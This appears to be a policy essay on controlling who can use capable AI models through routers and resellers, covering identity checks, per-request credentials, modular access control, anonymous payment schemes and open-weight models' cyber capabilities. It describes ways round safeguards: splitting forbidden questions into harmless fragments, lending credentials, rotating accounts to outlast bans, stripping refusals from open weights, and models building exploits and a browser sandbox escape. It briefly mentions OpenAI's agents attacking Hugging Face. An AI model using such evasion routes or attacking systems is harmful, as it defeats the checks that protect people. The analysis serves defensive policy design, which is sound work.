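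The system can fail badly when the intermediary bank lies about its customers, as Denmark's largest bank, Danske Bank, did. Danske acquired an Estonian branch when it bought another bank in 2007, and many of the branch's customers were from outside Estonia, including Russia. The branch let these customers move large sums with little or no oversight, and some of its employees helped them use shell companies to hide who owned the money.

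The customers needed American banks to process their dollar payments. When those banks asked about the branch's customers and controls, Danske misled them. According to the US Justice Department, Danske knew by February 2014 that some of the customers were making highly suspicious transactions and that the branch's controls were inadequate. It had learned this from internal audits, regulators and a whistleblower. American banks processed about $160 billion for these customers.

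In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit about $2.06 billion, part of which it could cover by paying other authorities. The forfeiture was about 1.3 cents for each dollar the bank had moved, although not all of that money was criminal.

Deutsche Bank was one of the banks that had processed the payments. New York's financial regulator also fined it $150 million in 2020 for failures in its dealings with Danske's Estonian branch, another foreign bank and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Deutsche Bank had its own duty to monitor the account, regardless of what Danske had told it.

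Danske's Estonian branch was in much the same position as a router that assures OpenAI it has investigated an abuser while protecting a valuable customer. US prosecutors could demand Danske's internal records and prove that its assurances were false. OpenAI would need contractual audit rights or a lawsuit to get similar evidence from a router.

### What model access lacks

Each regulated bank in a payment chain has duties to a public authority as well as to its business partners. The main differences are:

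| | Banking | Commerce's 2024 cloud proposal | Model access at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must identify customers | Each regulated bank, for its own customers | US providers and, through them, foreign resellers | Whoever the developer's rules or contracts require |
| Who supervises the checks | Bank supervisors | The Commerce Department | The developer, if it does so at all |
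| How long identity records last | At least five years under FATF's standards | Two years after closure or last use | No general legal minimum |
| What travels with each transaction | Normally the names of payer and recipient | Nothing comparable | Sometimes a safety identifier, usually without a name |
| What a failure can cost | Fines, criminal charges or the loss of a licence | Fines or, for wilful violations, prison | Usually loss of access or a claim for damages |

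A developer could impose some of these requirements by contract, for example by making a router keep identity records for five years, allow audits and pay a fixed sum for each breach. But it would have to persuade every intermediary to accept the terms. A router could also avoid them by dropping that developer's models, whereas a bank has to follow banking law to stay in business.

Governments can also extend customer identification duties to new kinds of intermediary. In 2026, US regulators proposed rules for companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value against a currency. According to FinCEN, the US agency that combats money laundering, a recent law requires these issuers to be treated as financial institutions and to run customer identification programmes. Lawmakers could place a similar duty on model routers, but they would have to define a router precisely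 enough to exclude ordinary applications.

### Laundering that gets through and customers who are shut out

Banks still appear to miss most criminal money, though the amount is hard to measure. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that about $1.6 trillion was laundered in 2009, and that authorities seized probably around 0.2% of the money flowing from crime. In a 2020 article, the researcher Ronald Pol called anti-money-laundering policy possibly the world's least effective policy experiment and put its effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1%.

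Both figures rest on rough estimates of hidden activity. They also count money that authorities recovered, so they leave out crimes that people abandoned because laundering the proceeds was too hard or expensive. They are good evidence against expecting identity checks to stop most abuse, but they don't show what would happen if banks asked for no identification.

US regulators proposed in 2026 to reserve enforcement for "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated technical defects, according to the accounting firm BDO. This would give a bank with a sound programme less reason to treat every unusual customer as a threat.

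Fear of penalties has led banks to drop lawful customers along with suspicious ones. In 2013 Barclays, worried about weak controls in the money transfer sector, moved to close the account of Dahabshiil, a large company that many Somalis abroad used to send money to their families. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction to keep its account. Without such a service, a family in Mogadishu could lose its income even if nobody suspected the family or its relatives of anything.

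The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, while the value of payments rose. Fear of fines was one reason, but the US Treasury concluded in its 2023 strategy on the problem that the main factor was profitability, which depends partly on the cost of compliance.

Routers would have to make the same calculation. A router that takes a 5.5% fee earns $5.50 from a customer who spends $100 a year. If a proper review cost $20, the router would need almost four years to recover that cost. It might then serve only large companies, or refuse customers from countries where documents are harder to check, including many who only want help with their code.

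### Whether any law requires identity checks for model access

No US or EU law appears to impose a general duty to check the identity of people who use AI models through an API. The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came closest, but the government soon lifted it.

Tam's *United States* describes bipartisan bills in Congress that would require audits, incident reports and tests before release. None of the bills had become law by late November. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September is voluntary. State laws go further but mainly regulate developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York will require large developers to register, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California and Illinois have similar laws. Neither summary mentions a duty to identify users.

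A US export rule of January 2025 introduced a "Know Your Customer" vetting form as part of new controls on chip manufacturing, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The rule does not apply to someone who sends questions to a model.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but lets them choose how. The accompanying voluntary code of practice mentions limiting access to vetted users as one possible measure. A developer could therefore use identity checks to help meet its duties, though the Act does not require them.

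Since January 2023, China's binding regulations on "deep synthesis", which cover services that generate text, images and speech, have required providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone number or an ID card. Providers may not let unverified users publish content through the service. The rule is aimed largely at what people publish, and transfer stations that ignore China's registration requirements are unlikely to follow it.

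*A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that identity checks may make sense for early access to the most advanced systems in critical areas. It opposes broader identification duties because they could discourage speech and innovation and expose private information. It also questions whether regulators could separate risky cybersecurity work from routine work, and argues that they should first test stronger penalties and better enforcement.

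American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a rule a clerk can apply by counting. No similar number identifies a dangerous request to an AI model. A law could avoid this problem by applying to particular models, such as OpenAI's specialised cyber models, whose users the company already vets. Such a law would change little for customers who deal directly with OpenAI, but it could make a cloud platform or reseller legally responsible for checking the people to whom it passes on access.

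## Proposals to attach the check to each request

Even if the law required intermediaries to check their customers, the developer would still have to rely on every intermediary to do it. Some researchers have proposed checking a user's permission only when she makes a request that calls for restricted knowledge. Most people would then never face a check. A vetted user could in principle get the same access through a router as on the developer's own website.

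### Content categories and the proof each one needs

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that a filter can't make the right decision from the text of a request alone. Its example is the question "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?", which could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants to alter a virus so that the immune system doesn't recognize it. Refusing to answer fails the researcher, but answering such questions lets an attacker split a forbidden question into ordinary-looking ones and ask them one by one.

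Wybitul, a researcher at ETH Zurich, wants developers and subject experts to sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof each category requires. In his example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The experts would first have to split broad topics into parts. For example, they would separate knowledge about growing a dangerous pathogen into how to obtain it, cultivate it, purify it and use special equipment. They would then rate each part by how often it is used for harmless and harmful purposes.

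The ID check would mainly deter abuse and leave a record for investigators. Wybitul puts its one-time cost at under $2 per user, although the identity service he cites, Stripe Identity, lists prices starting at $2. At that price, checking all 8 million OpenRouter users would cost $16 million, almost a third of the company's annualised revenue. Checking only those who ask for restricted knowledge would cost far less. The estimate excludes the biosafety certificate, which takes the user much more effort.

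### The virology example, step by step

The developer also needs a way to recognise restricted knowledge. It could train a separate model for each set of permissions, but Wybitul considers dozens of models impractical. It could use classifiers outside the model, which already exist, but these are often less capable than the model and an attacker can exploit the gap. His own idea is to put expert modules inside the model, small parts of the network that each hold the knowledge of one category. The question about surface proteins would then go through these steps:

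1. The model begins to answer, because its training has made it helpful.
2. It detects that the question is about virology and activates its virology module, which contains the relevant knowledge.
3. A mechanism outside the model registers the activation.
4. The mechanism looks in the developer's database to see whether the user has permission for virology.
5. If she has, the model finishes its answer. If she hasn't, the system stops it and can tell her which check she needs to pass.

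This design is attractive because disguising the question wouldn't help. A prompt that kept the module switched off would also keep the model from using the knowledge inside it.

Wybitul would build such a model by combining two existing methods. The developer would first remove the restricted knowledge from a model, then train a new model to imitate the cleaned one. This training would use gradient routing, so that examples from a restricted category change only that category's module. Wybitul describes the combination as entirely theoretical. He built neither the modules nor the look-up, and he calculated only an estimate of how many requests a check would affect.

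### What researchers have tested since

Removable modules work in small models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and four special subjects, each with its own module: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The operator switches modules on or off before the model answers, so the system does not have to detect the topic of a request.

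The clearest figures come from a simpler trial with children's stories. With the module for alien stories on and the module for deadline stories off, the model predicted alien stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 99% of its training, but deadline stories only as well as one that had completed 61%. The equivalent figure for a model that had never seen the deadline stories was 65%, so switching off the module worked about as well as leaving out the data. The model still reached 61% because general knowledge helped it predict those stories.

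In the trial with real subjects, restoring a switched-off ability by further training was about as hard as teaching the model an ability it had never learned. But the attacker had only 512 text samples, and Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with more data could recover part of the ability. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, about a seventh of the number DeepSeek's R1 uses for each token.

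In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) added private modules to the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B and used a signal separate from the prompt to control whether the model could use them. They tested this permission check by impersonating privileged users, omitting the permission data, or sending it in the wrong format. The private modules didn't run in any of the 96 cases where the system should have denied access.

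Those modules held skills in using software tools, not dangerous knowledge, and the public part of the model may have had some of the same skills. With the private modules on, the model's score rose from 50.7% to 72.0% on one test of tool use but fell from 15.0% to 14.4% on another. Huang and Singh also assumed that attackers couldn't tamper with the service that identifies users. When requests come through a router, that assumption is the hardest to meet.

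### Vetting the purpose, or the whole system

Wybitul's checks establish a user's identity and qualifications, but not what she is working on. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes checking her intended use as well. A user would submit a statement of intended use, much as scientists submit risky experiments to a university review board. The developer would check her ID, lists of known terrorists, news coverage and her past requests. After approval, the developer would watch for signs that her use no longer matched her statement, such as a sudden rise in volume or a change of account owner.

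Shah and colleagues describe two ways to apply the result of an eligibility check. The developer can offer everyone the same model and check permission only when someone tries to use a restricted ability, as Wybitul proposes. Or it can give vetted users a separate, secured endpoint (an address to which software sends requests) and give everyone else a model without the ability. Shah and colleagues report no test of either approach and call the field emerging. If requests came through a router, the developer would lose most of the evidence they want it to use.

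*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) sorts whole AI systems, instead of requests, into three tiers. Tier 1 is for learning, and anyone may use it anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development and requires registration. Its more capable systems also require identity checks and monitoring. Tier 3 covers systems at or near the frontier, which only vetted organisations could use, and only for approved purposes. The operator would record their identities, log their use and be able to slow down or revoke their access.

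A system's tier is the highest of four ratings: its capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in its field, and its declared use and safety record. A developer therefore can't move a powerful system into Tier 1 by calling it educational. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to define the tiers.

This is simpler to administer than content categories, but much blunter. Fable 5, for example, would probably fall into Tier 3 and be closed to nearly all its users, even those who never ask about viruses or software flaws. Toh and Jain acknowledge that MAIAM is a governance framework rather than a technical mechanism, and they don't explain how a router would pass on the identity that Tier 3 requires.

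### A credential that travels with the request

The fourth step of the virology example fails in a chain of intermediaries, because the developer's database lists the router and not the virologist. She would have to send proof of her permission with the question. If she used a laboratory application that reached the model through a router, it could work like this:

1. A verifier, perhaps a national biosafety authority, checks her ID and certificate. It signs a digital credential stating that the holder may use high-risk virology until a certain date. The credential works only with a secret code stored on her hardware security key.
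2. When she asks a question, her security key signs it together with the time and a number that she never uses again.
3. The application and the router forward the signed question and the credential, which she has encrypted so that only the developer can open it.
4. The developer checks both signatures, makes sure that the verifier hasn't revoked the credential and that the number is new, and compares the permission with the tier she wants.
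5. If everything matches, the developer opens the tier for that one request. Otherwise its standard safeguards apply.

If a cloud platform runs the model, the platform has to do the checking or ask the developer to do it. The arrangement would solve some of the problems in the earlier cases but not others:

| Problem | Result with a credential on each request |
|---|---|
| One vetted user shares a router's API key with 999 others | Only her requests get the extra access |
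| The router never checks its users | They get the standard safeguards |
| The router invents an approved user | The developer rejects the false signature |
| A vetted user lends her security key | The borrower gets through |
| A vetted user passes on the answers | The developer doesn't notice |
| An attacker splits a task into harmless-looking questions | Each question outside a restricted category gets an answer |

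A router couldn't create this credential itself, as it does OpenAI's safety identifiers, so the developer would depend on the verifier instead of the router. A verifier that accepted forged certificates would do as much damage as a negligent router, but there could be far fewer verifiers than routers, so the developer could inspect them more closely.

Applications complicate the second step because they usually add their own instructions to a question. The virologist can sign her own words but not text she never sees, so a dishonest application could add a second question below hers and use her permission to get it answered. *AEX* (2026), a protocol for signing a model's answers, would help her detect a substituted answer because it ties the answer to the request she made, without requiring every company on the way to forward that request byte for byte. It doesn't prove to the developer that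 she is eligible.

### Lent keys, shared answers and harmless fragments

Like OpenAI's hardware passkey, the security key stops a thief but not a vetted user who chooses to help someone else. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests which biological questions models refuse, lists shared and faked credentials among the main obstacles to giving verified researchers access, along with the difficulty of checking intent as well as identity.

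A daily limit would make a lent credential less useful. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites recent work on anonymous credentials with built-in limits and on tokens that the holder can't transfer. With a limit of 100 requests a day, the virologist couldn't supply a reseller that has hundreds of customers, but she could still help one person with a dangerous project. She could also send that person the answers, which no check on requests can prevent.

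Wybitul's proposal partly addresses harmful tasks that are split across several requests. His system would refuse ambiguous questions in restricted categories by default, so an attacker would need real credentials instead of clever wording. That works for the question about surface proteins. But he concedes that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work also needs. A question about keeping a culture at a steady temperature could come from a brewer, and it would be unreasonable for a developer to ask brewers for a biosafety certificate. Detecting a harmful project made up of such questions would still require monitoring across requests.

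### Proving eligibility without giving a name

A system that connects people's names with their most sensitive questions could leak or be used for surveillance. Wybitul replies that developers should adopt clear privacy policies and use tools like Anthropic's Clio, which studies usage without exposing individual conversations. Users would still have to trust the developer to do so, though cryptography could reduce that need.

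The simplest designs separate payment from use. In a draft by the internet standards body IETF (2025), a provider sells a customer credits and signs them without seeing the code she has chosen. When she spends a credit, she reveals the code. The provider recognises its own signature but can't link the credit to the sale.

*ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Buterin, presents the most fully worked-out design for AI models. A user pays a deposit and adds a code made from a secret key to a public list. With each request, her software produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof shows that her code is on the list and that her deposit covers the cost. It doesn't reveal which code is hers, so the provider can't tell from the payment whether two requests came from the same person.

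Each request uses up a numbered ticket, and anyone who uses a ticket twice gives away her secret key. The provider receives a number *y* with each request:

*y* = *k* + *a* × *x*

The secret key is *k*, *a* depends on the key and the ticket, and *x* is calculated from the text of the request. The provider knows *x* and *y*, which isn't enough to find *k*. Suppose *k* is 7 and *a* is 3. A request with *x* = 2 gives *y* = 13. If the user sends a different request on the same ticket, with *x* = 5, the provider also receives *y* = 22 and can solve both equations:

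*a* = (22 − 13) ÷ (5 − 2) = 3

*k* = 13 − 3 × 2 = 7

The provider can use the key to claim the user's deposit. Real keys are far too large to guess. She also pays a second deposit, which the provider can have destroyed if she breaks its usage policy. The provider can't keep this money, so it gains nothing from a false accusation.

Crapis and Buterin's proof shows that someone has paid, but not that they are qualified. A verifier could keep a list of only people who hold a biosafety certificate. The same kind of proof would then show that a request came from someone on the list without revealing who.

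The anonymity has limits. In the discussion below the proposal, a former engineer at the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the length and timing of answers could reveal which requests belong together. He suggested selling answers in a few fixed sizes, at an extra cost of roughly 20% to 40%. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026), which examined more than 175,000 real prompts, warns against relying on anonymity alone, because a provider may recognise the author of a prompt from what she writes.

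Better anonymity also makes it harder to detect a task split across several requests. *SharedRequest* (2026) shuffles many users' prompts together with fake ones before the provider sees them. This protects privacy by creating something like a pooled account. For a restricted tier, a fixed pseudonym signed by the verifier seems a better compromise. The developer could see that 20 questions came from the same virologist and block her, but only the verifier would know her name. The verifier could disclose it after serious misuse. Fully unlinkable credits are better suited to ordinary requests.

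### Researchers without the right certificate

Wybitul accepts that his system could exclude legitimate researchers in countries that do not issue biosafety certificates. He suggests that developers work with regional authorities and approve these researchers individually in the meantime. Individual approval would bring back the judgement calls that make OpenAI's most permissive cyber tier hard for independent researchers to reach, and companies could make different decisions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, found that cloud providers already check their customers inconsistently.

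Other records could take the place of a certificate. Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (*πCreds*, 2026) use a language model to draw a conclusion from someone's authenticated e-mails, code, health or financial data and turn it into a credential that keeps the records private. A virologist might prove her experience this way even if her country issued no certificate. However, people can arrange their records to mislead the model. They studied this risk with a credential for knowledge of consumer products, where a mistake would matter much less than in virology.

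### When the system misjudges a question

Classifier errors will sometimes lead the system to require a certificate for a harmless question. Wybitul replies that a developer can begin with requests it would refuse anyway, so that the check only adds an option for honest users. When the classifier is unsure, the system could let the model answer but keep a more detailed record, or review the answer before the user sees it.

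To show that even a crude system would be tolerable, he estimated what share of requests would need a check if every question about pathogens required one. He searched the topic labels of a million Claude conversations for words such as "virus" and "immune" and arrived at 0.85%. For comparison, he notes that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly refused about 0.5% of requests. A user would need to pass the check only once, whereas a refusal blocks the user every time.

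The estimate covers only one field and comes from chats on Claude's own website by users on free and standard paid plans. A similar rule for cybersecurity could affect many more requests, since programming is one of the main uses of these models. The share would also vary greatly between intermediaries. A router's general traffic might include few questions about pathogens, but an application for vaccine laboratories might need a credential for almost every request.

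## How much protection an imperfect check gives

Every eligibility check, whether at sign-up or on each request, lets some ineligible people through. The remaining protection depends on how many checks a user has to pass, how many places she can try and how much a new account costs her. The error rates and prices in the calculations below are assumed for illustration.

### Two checks in a row, or twenty places to try

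Suppose a developer and a router both check each user, and each check stops 95% of the people who aren't eligible. If the two checks fail independently, the share who pass both is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

Out of 10,000 ineligible users, 500 would pass one check but only 25 would pass both.

However, users can choose where to buy. Suppose 20 outlets sell access to the same model, each with a single check that stops 95%, and an ineligible user tries them all. The chance that at least one admits her is:

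1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

With five outlets, her chance of getting access would be 23%. If the developer also checked her once and applied its decision at all 20 outlets, her chance would fall to 0.05 × 0.64, or about 3%. A single decision by the developer therefore protects better than 20 separate decisions by its intermediaries, provided the developer can recognise her at each outlet.

The weakest outlet matters most. If 19 outlets each stop 99.9% of ineligible users and one stops only half, an ineligible user who tries all 20 still gets in 51% of the time. The developer would gain more by dropping that one outlet than by improving the other 19. This is a good argument for approving routers individually, as OpenAI now does, although individual approval does not cover unauthorised resellers, which are also outlets.

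### When the same document works everywhere

Real checks rarely fail independently. Suppose 5% of ineligible users have a forged passport that every check accepts, and the other 95% have nothing that works anywhere. Each check still stops 95% of them, but the combined results are very different:

| | Checks fail independently | The same forged passport passes every check |
|---|---|---|
| Share who pass both the developer and the router | 0.25% | 5% |
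| Share who get in through at least one of 20 outlets | 64% | 5% |

The second check now adds nothing, because anyone who passes the first also passes the second. But trying more outlets doesn't help anyone either. If a developer and a router use the same identity-verification company, their results will probably be close to the right-hand column. The router would add more protection by checking something else, such as the user's employer, than by asking for the same passport again.

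A shared ban list also links the checks, but in the developer's favour. If the other 19 outlets always recognise a user whom the first has refused, her overall chance of getting access falls from 64% to 5%. If each recognises her only half the time, it is still 41%. But her chance may improve with each refusal, because she can learn from it what to change.

### A million applicants, 100 of them ineligible

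Now suppose a million people apply for access and 100 of them are ineligible. The check stops 95% of those 100 and wrongly refuses 1% of everyone else:

Correct refusals: 100 × 0.95 = 95

Wrongful refusals: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Share of refusals that are correct: 95 ÷ 10,094 ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of the people refused are eligible, even though the check kept out 95 of the 100 people it was meant to stop. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and a developer shouldn't pass it on to other services as if it were proof.

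The check wrongly refuses about 105 eligible people for every ineligible person it stops, so it is worthwhile only if admitting an ineligible person does more than 105 times as much harm as refusing an eligible one. That is plausible only for a model with dangerous capabilities. The comparison leaves out the time that everyone else spends on the check.

Adding a second, independent check of the same quality would stop about five more ineligible people and wrongly refuse about 9,900 more eligible ones. Reserving strict checks for a capability tier that few people need makes more sense. If only 10,000 people apply for the tier, including all 100 ineligible ones, the check correctly refuses 95 people and wrongly refuses 99, so almost half of its refusals are correct even though the check is no more accurate.

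An eligibility check on a restricted tier works only if ineligible people need that tier. Companies that copy models can get much of what they want from the ordinary version, so the check wouldn't stop them. Honest applicants who are refused lose less if they keep ordinary access than if they are locked out completely. Wybitul suggests that developers introduce such checks for some users first, measure the effect on them, and then adjust how strict the checks are.

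Appeals can correct most wrongful refusals. Suppose all 10,094 refused applicants appeal, and reviewers readmit 99% of the honest ones and 10% of the ineligible ones. Only about 100 honest people would still lack access, but the number of ineligible people with access would rise from five to about 15. At half an hour per case, the reviews would occupy three people for a year. This seems worthwhile for an ordinary model. For a tier with dangerous capabilities, the ten extra admissions could matter more, so the reviewers would need better evidence than the original check had.

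### The cost of coming back after a ban

A ban stops a user only until she gets another account. Leaving aside what she pays for the model itself, the cost of continued use is:

price of an account × period of use ÷ time before each ban

For 30 days of uninterrupted use, this gives:

| Price of a replacement account | Time before a ban | Accounts needed | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 30 days | 1 | $20 |
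| $20 | 1 day | 30 | $600 |
| $20 | 2 hours | 360 | $7,200 |
| $500 | 2 hours | 360 | $180,000 |

A stricter identity check raises the price of an account, and better monitoring shortens the time before a ban. Doubling the price has the same effect as halving the time. Anthropic reportedly bans many accounts used for copying its models after about two hours.

A student who wants cheap programming help would probably give up well before $600, but a company that trains its own models could pay even $180,000 a month if the answers were valuable enough. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would have cost $480,000 at $20 each, or 3 cents for each of the 16 million exchanges. At $500 each, they would have cost $12 million, or 75 cents per exchange.

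States and companies can also avoid some of these costs. A state can issue a genuine passport in a false name, and a company can ask its own employees to open accounts. Stricter document checks then mostly make getting past the check more expensive for people without such help.

Software makers have long had a similar aim. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that the industry considered eliminating exploits unrealistic, so it tried to make them too expensive for anyone without an almost unlimited budget.

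Resellers weaken this deterrent by spreading the cost among their buyers. If 800 people use a service that spends $7,200 a month on replacement accounts, each pays $9 a month, which may help explain the low prices resellers advertise.

Fast bans also do little against someone who needs only one dangerous answer, since a single account may be enough.

### The objection from open-weight models

Someone can avoid all these checks by downloading an open-weight model. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that the agencies no longer believed AI's hacking abilities could be limited to well-meaning users.

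How far this undermines a check depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of general capability. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 separate tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from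 the previous November.

CAISI, the US government's counterpart to UK AISI, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the second test doesn't show that either model could attack a well-protected company. But UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to maximize their performance. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. When another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused a task, they tried again a few times.

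Later estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones are mixed. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, Moonshot's July model, well below the newest closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had announced in August.

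Anthropic's own tests suggest a shorter lag. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI had placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, yet Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only four months after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders. But this is one benchmark, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai.

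Anthropic also altered GLM-5.3 to weaken its refusals and found that the model could still do most of its normal tasks. Anyone with the weights and some skill could do the same, and Z.ai couldn't withdraw their copy. On these figures, a check on who can use a closed model's hacking abilities can delay an attacker by perhaps four to seven months before they can run a comparable model themselves.

The usual reply is that defenders can use those months to find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar model. Even Z.ai acted on this idea. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while giving selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly given safety as a reason for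 such a delay before.

### Whether defenders used the head start

The best evidence that they did comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. After getting access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That is about 14 times the earlier monthly average.

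Restricted access doesn't account for all of the change, which Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes both to more capable models and to better techniques for using them. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6, which wasn't reserved for vetted defenders, had already found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in February, more than people reported in any single month of 2025.

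Similar work seems to be happening elsewhere. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Mythos, though users may not have installed the fixes.

In an experiment that Epoch AI published in October, researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and the public code changes made since that version's release. The model had to work out which changes fixed security flaws, then build an attack on people who didn't have the fixes yet. It succeeded against all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The attacks could steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened the attacker's web page.

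*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that in each case the model also rediscovered an unpublished flaw that let it escape the browser's isolated process. Mozilla closed that flaw on 27 October, after the researchers reported it. Six months of work with stronger models had therefore left a serious flaw that an open-weight model could find. Without the April repairs, though, attackers might have had many more flaws to choose from. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed despite costing about $100,000.

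Patches can help attackers for a while, because the changed code reveals the flaw. Given 18 recent Firefox patches by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the flaws. It also used 21 patches to the core of Windows to produce eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. In another Anthropic test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined a recently disclosed Chrome flaw with another known one. Kumari reports that this took eight hours and cost $20.40.

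A head start therefore protects only people who install the updates in time. Browsers often update themselves, but a hospital may need months to test a change to its equipment. The blogger jyn, who warned in September that the defenders' time was running out, thought installing the repairs was harder than finding the flaws. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a warning that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Open-weight models can help defenders too. The same article reports that the AI company Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents.

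The case for using checks to gain time is weaker in biology. A software company can patch millions of computers overnight, but nobody can do the same for people exposed to a toxin or a new virus. UK AISI also warns that its estimate covers only hacking abilities, so the lag in biology may be longer or shorter.

If a cybersecurity check mainly delays attackers by a few months, a developer should apply it strictly when a model is new and relax it once open-weight models can do the same things. By then the check inconveniences honest users more than attackers. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier, which reduces refusals only on older models, works a little like this, though OpenAI may have other reasons for treating older models differently.
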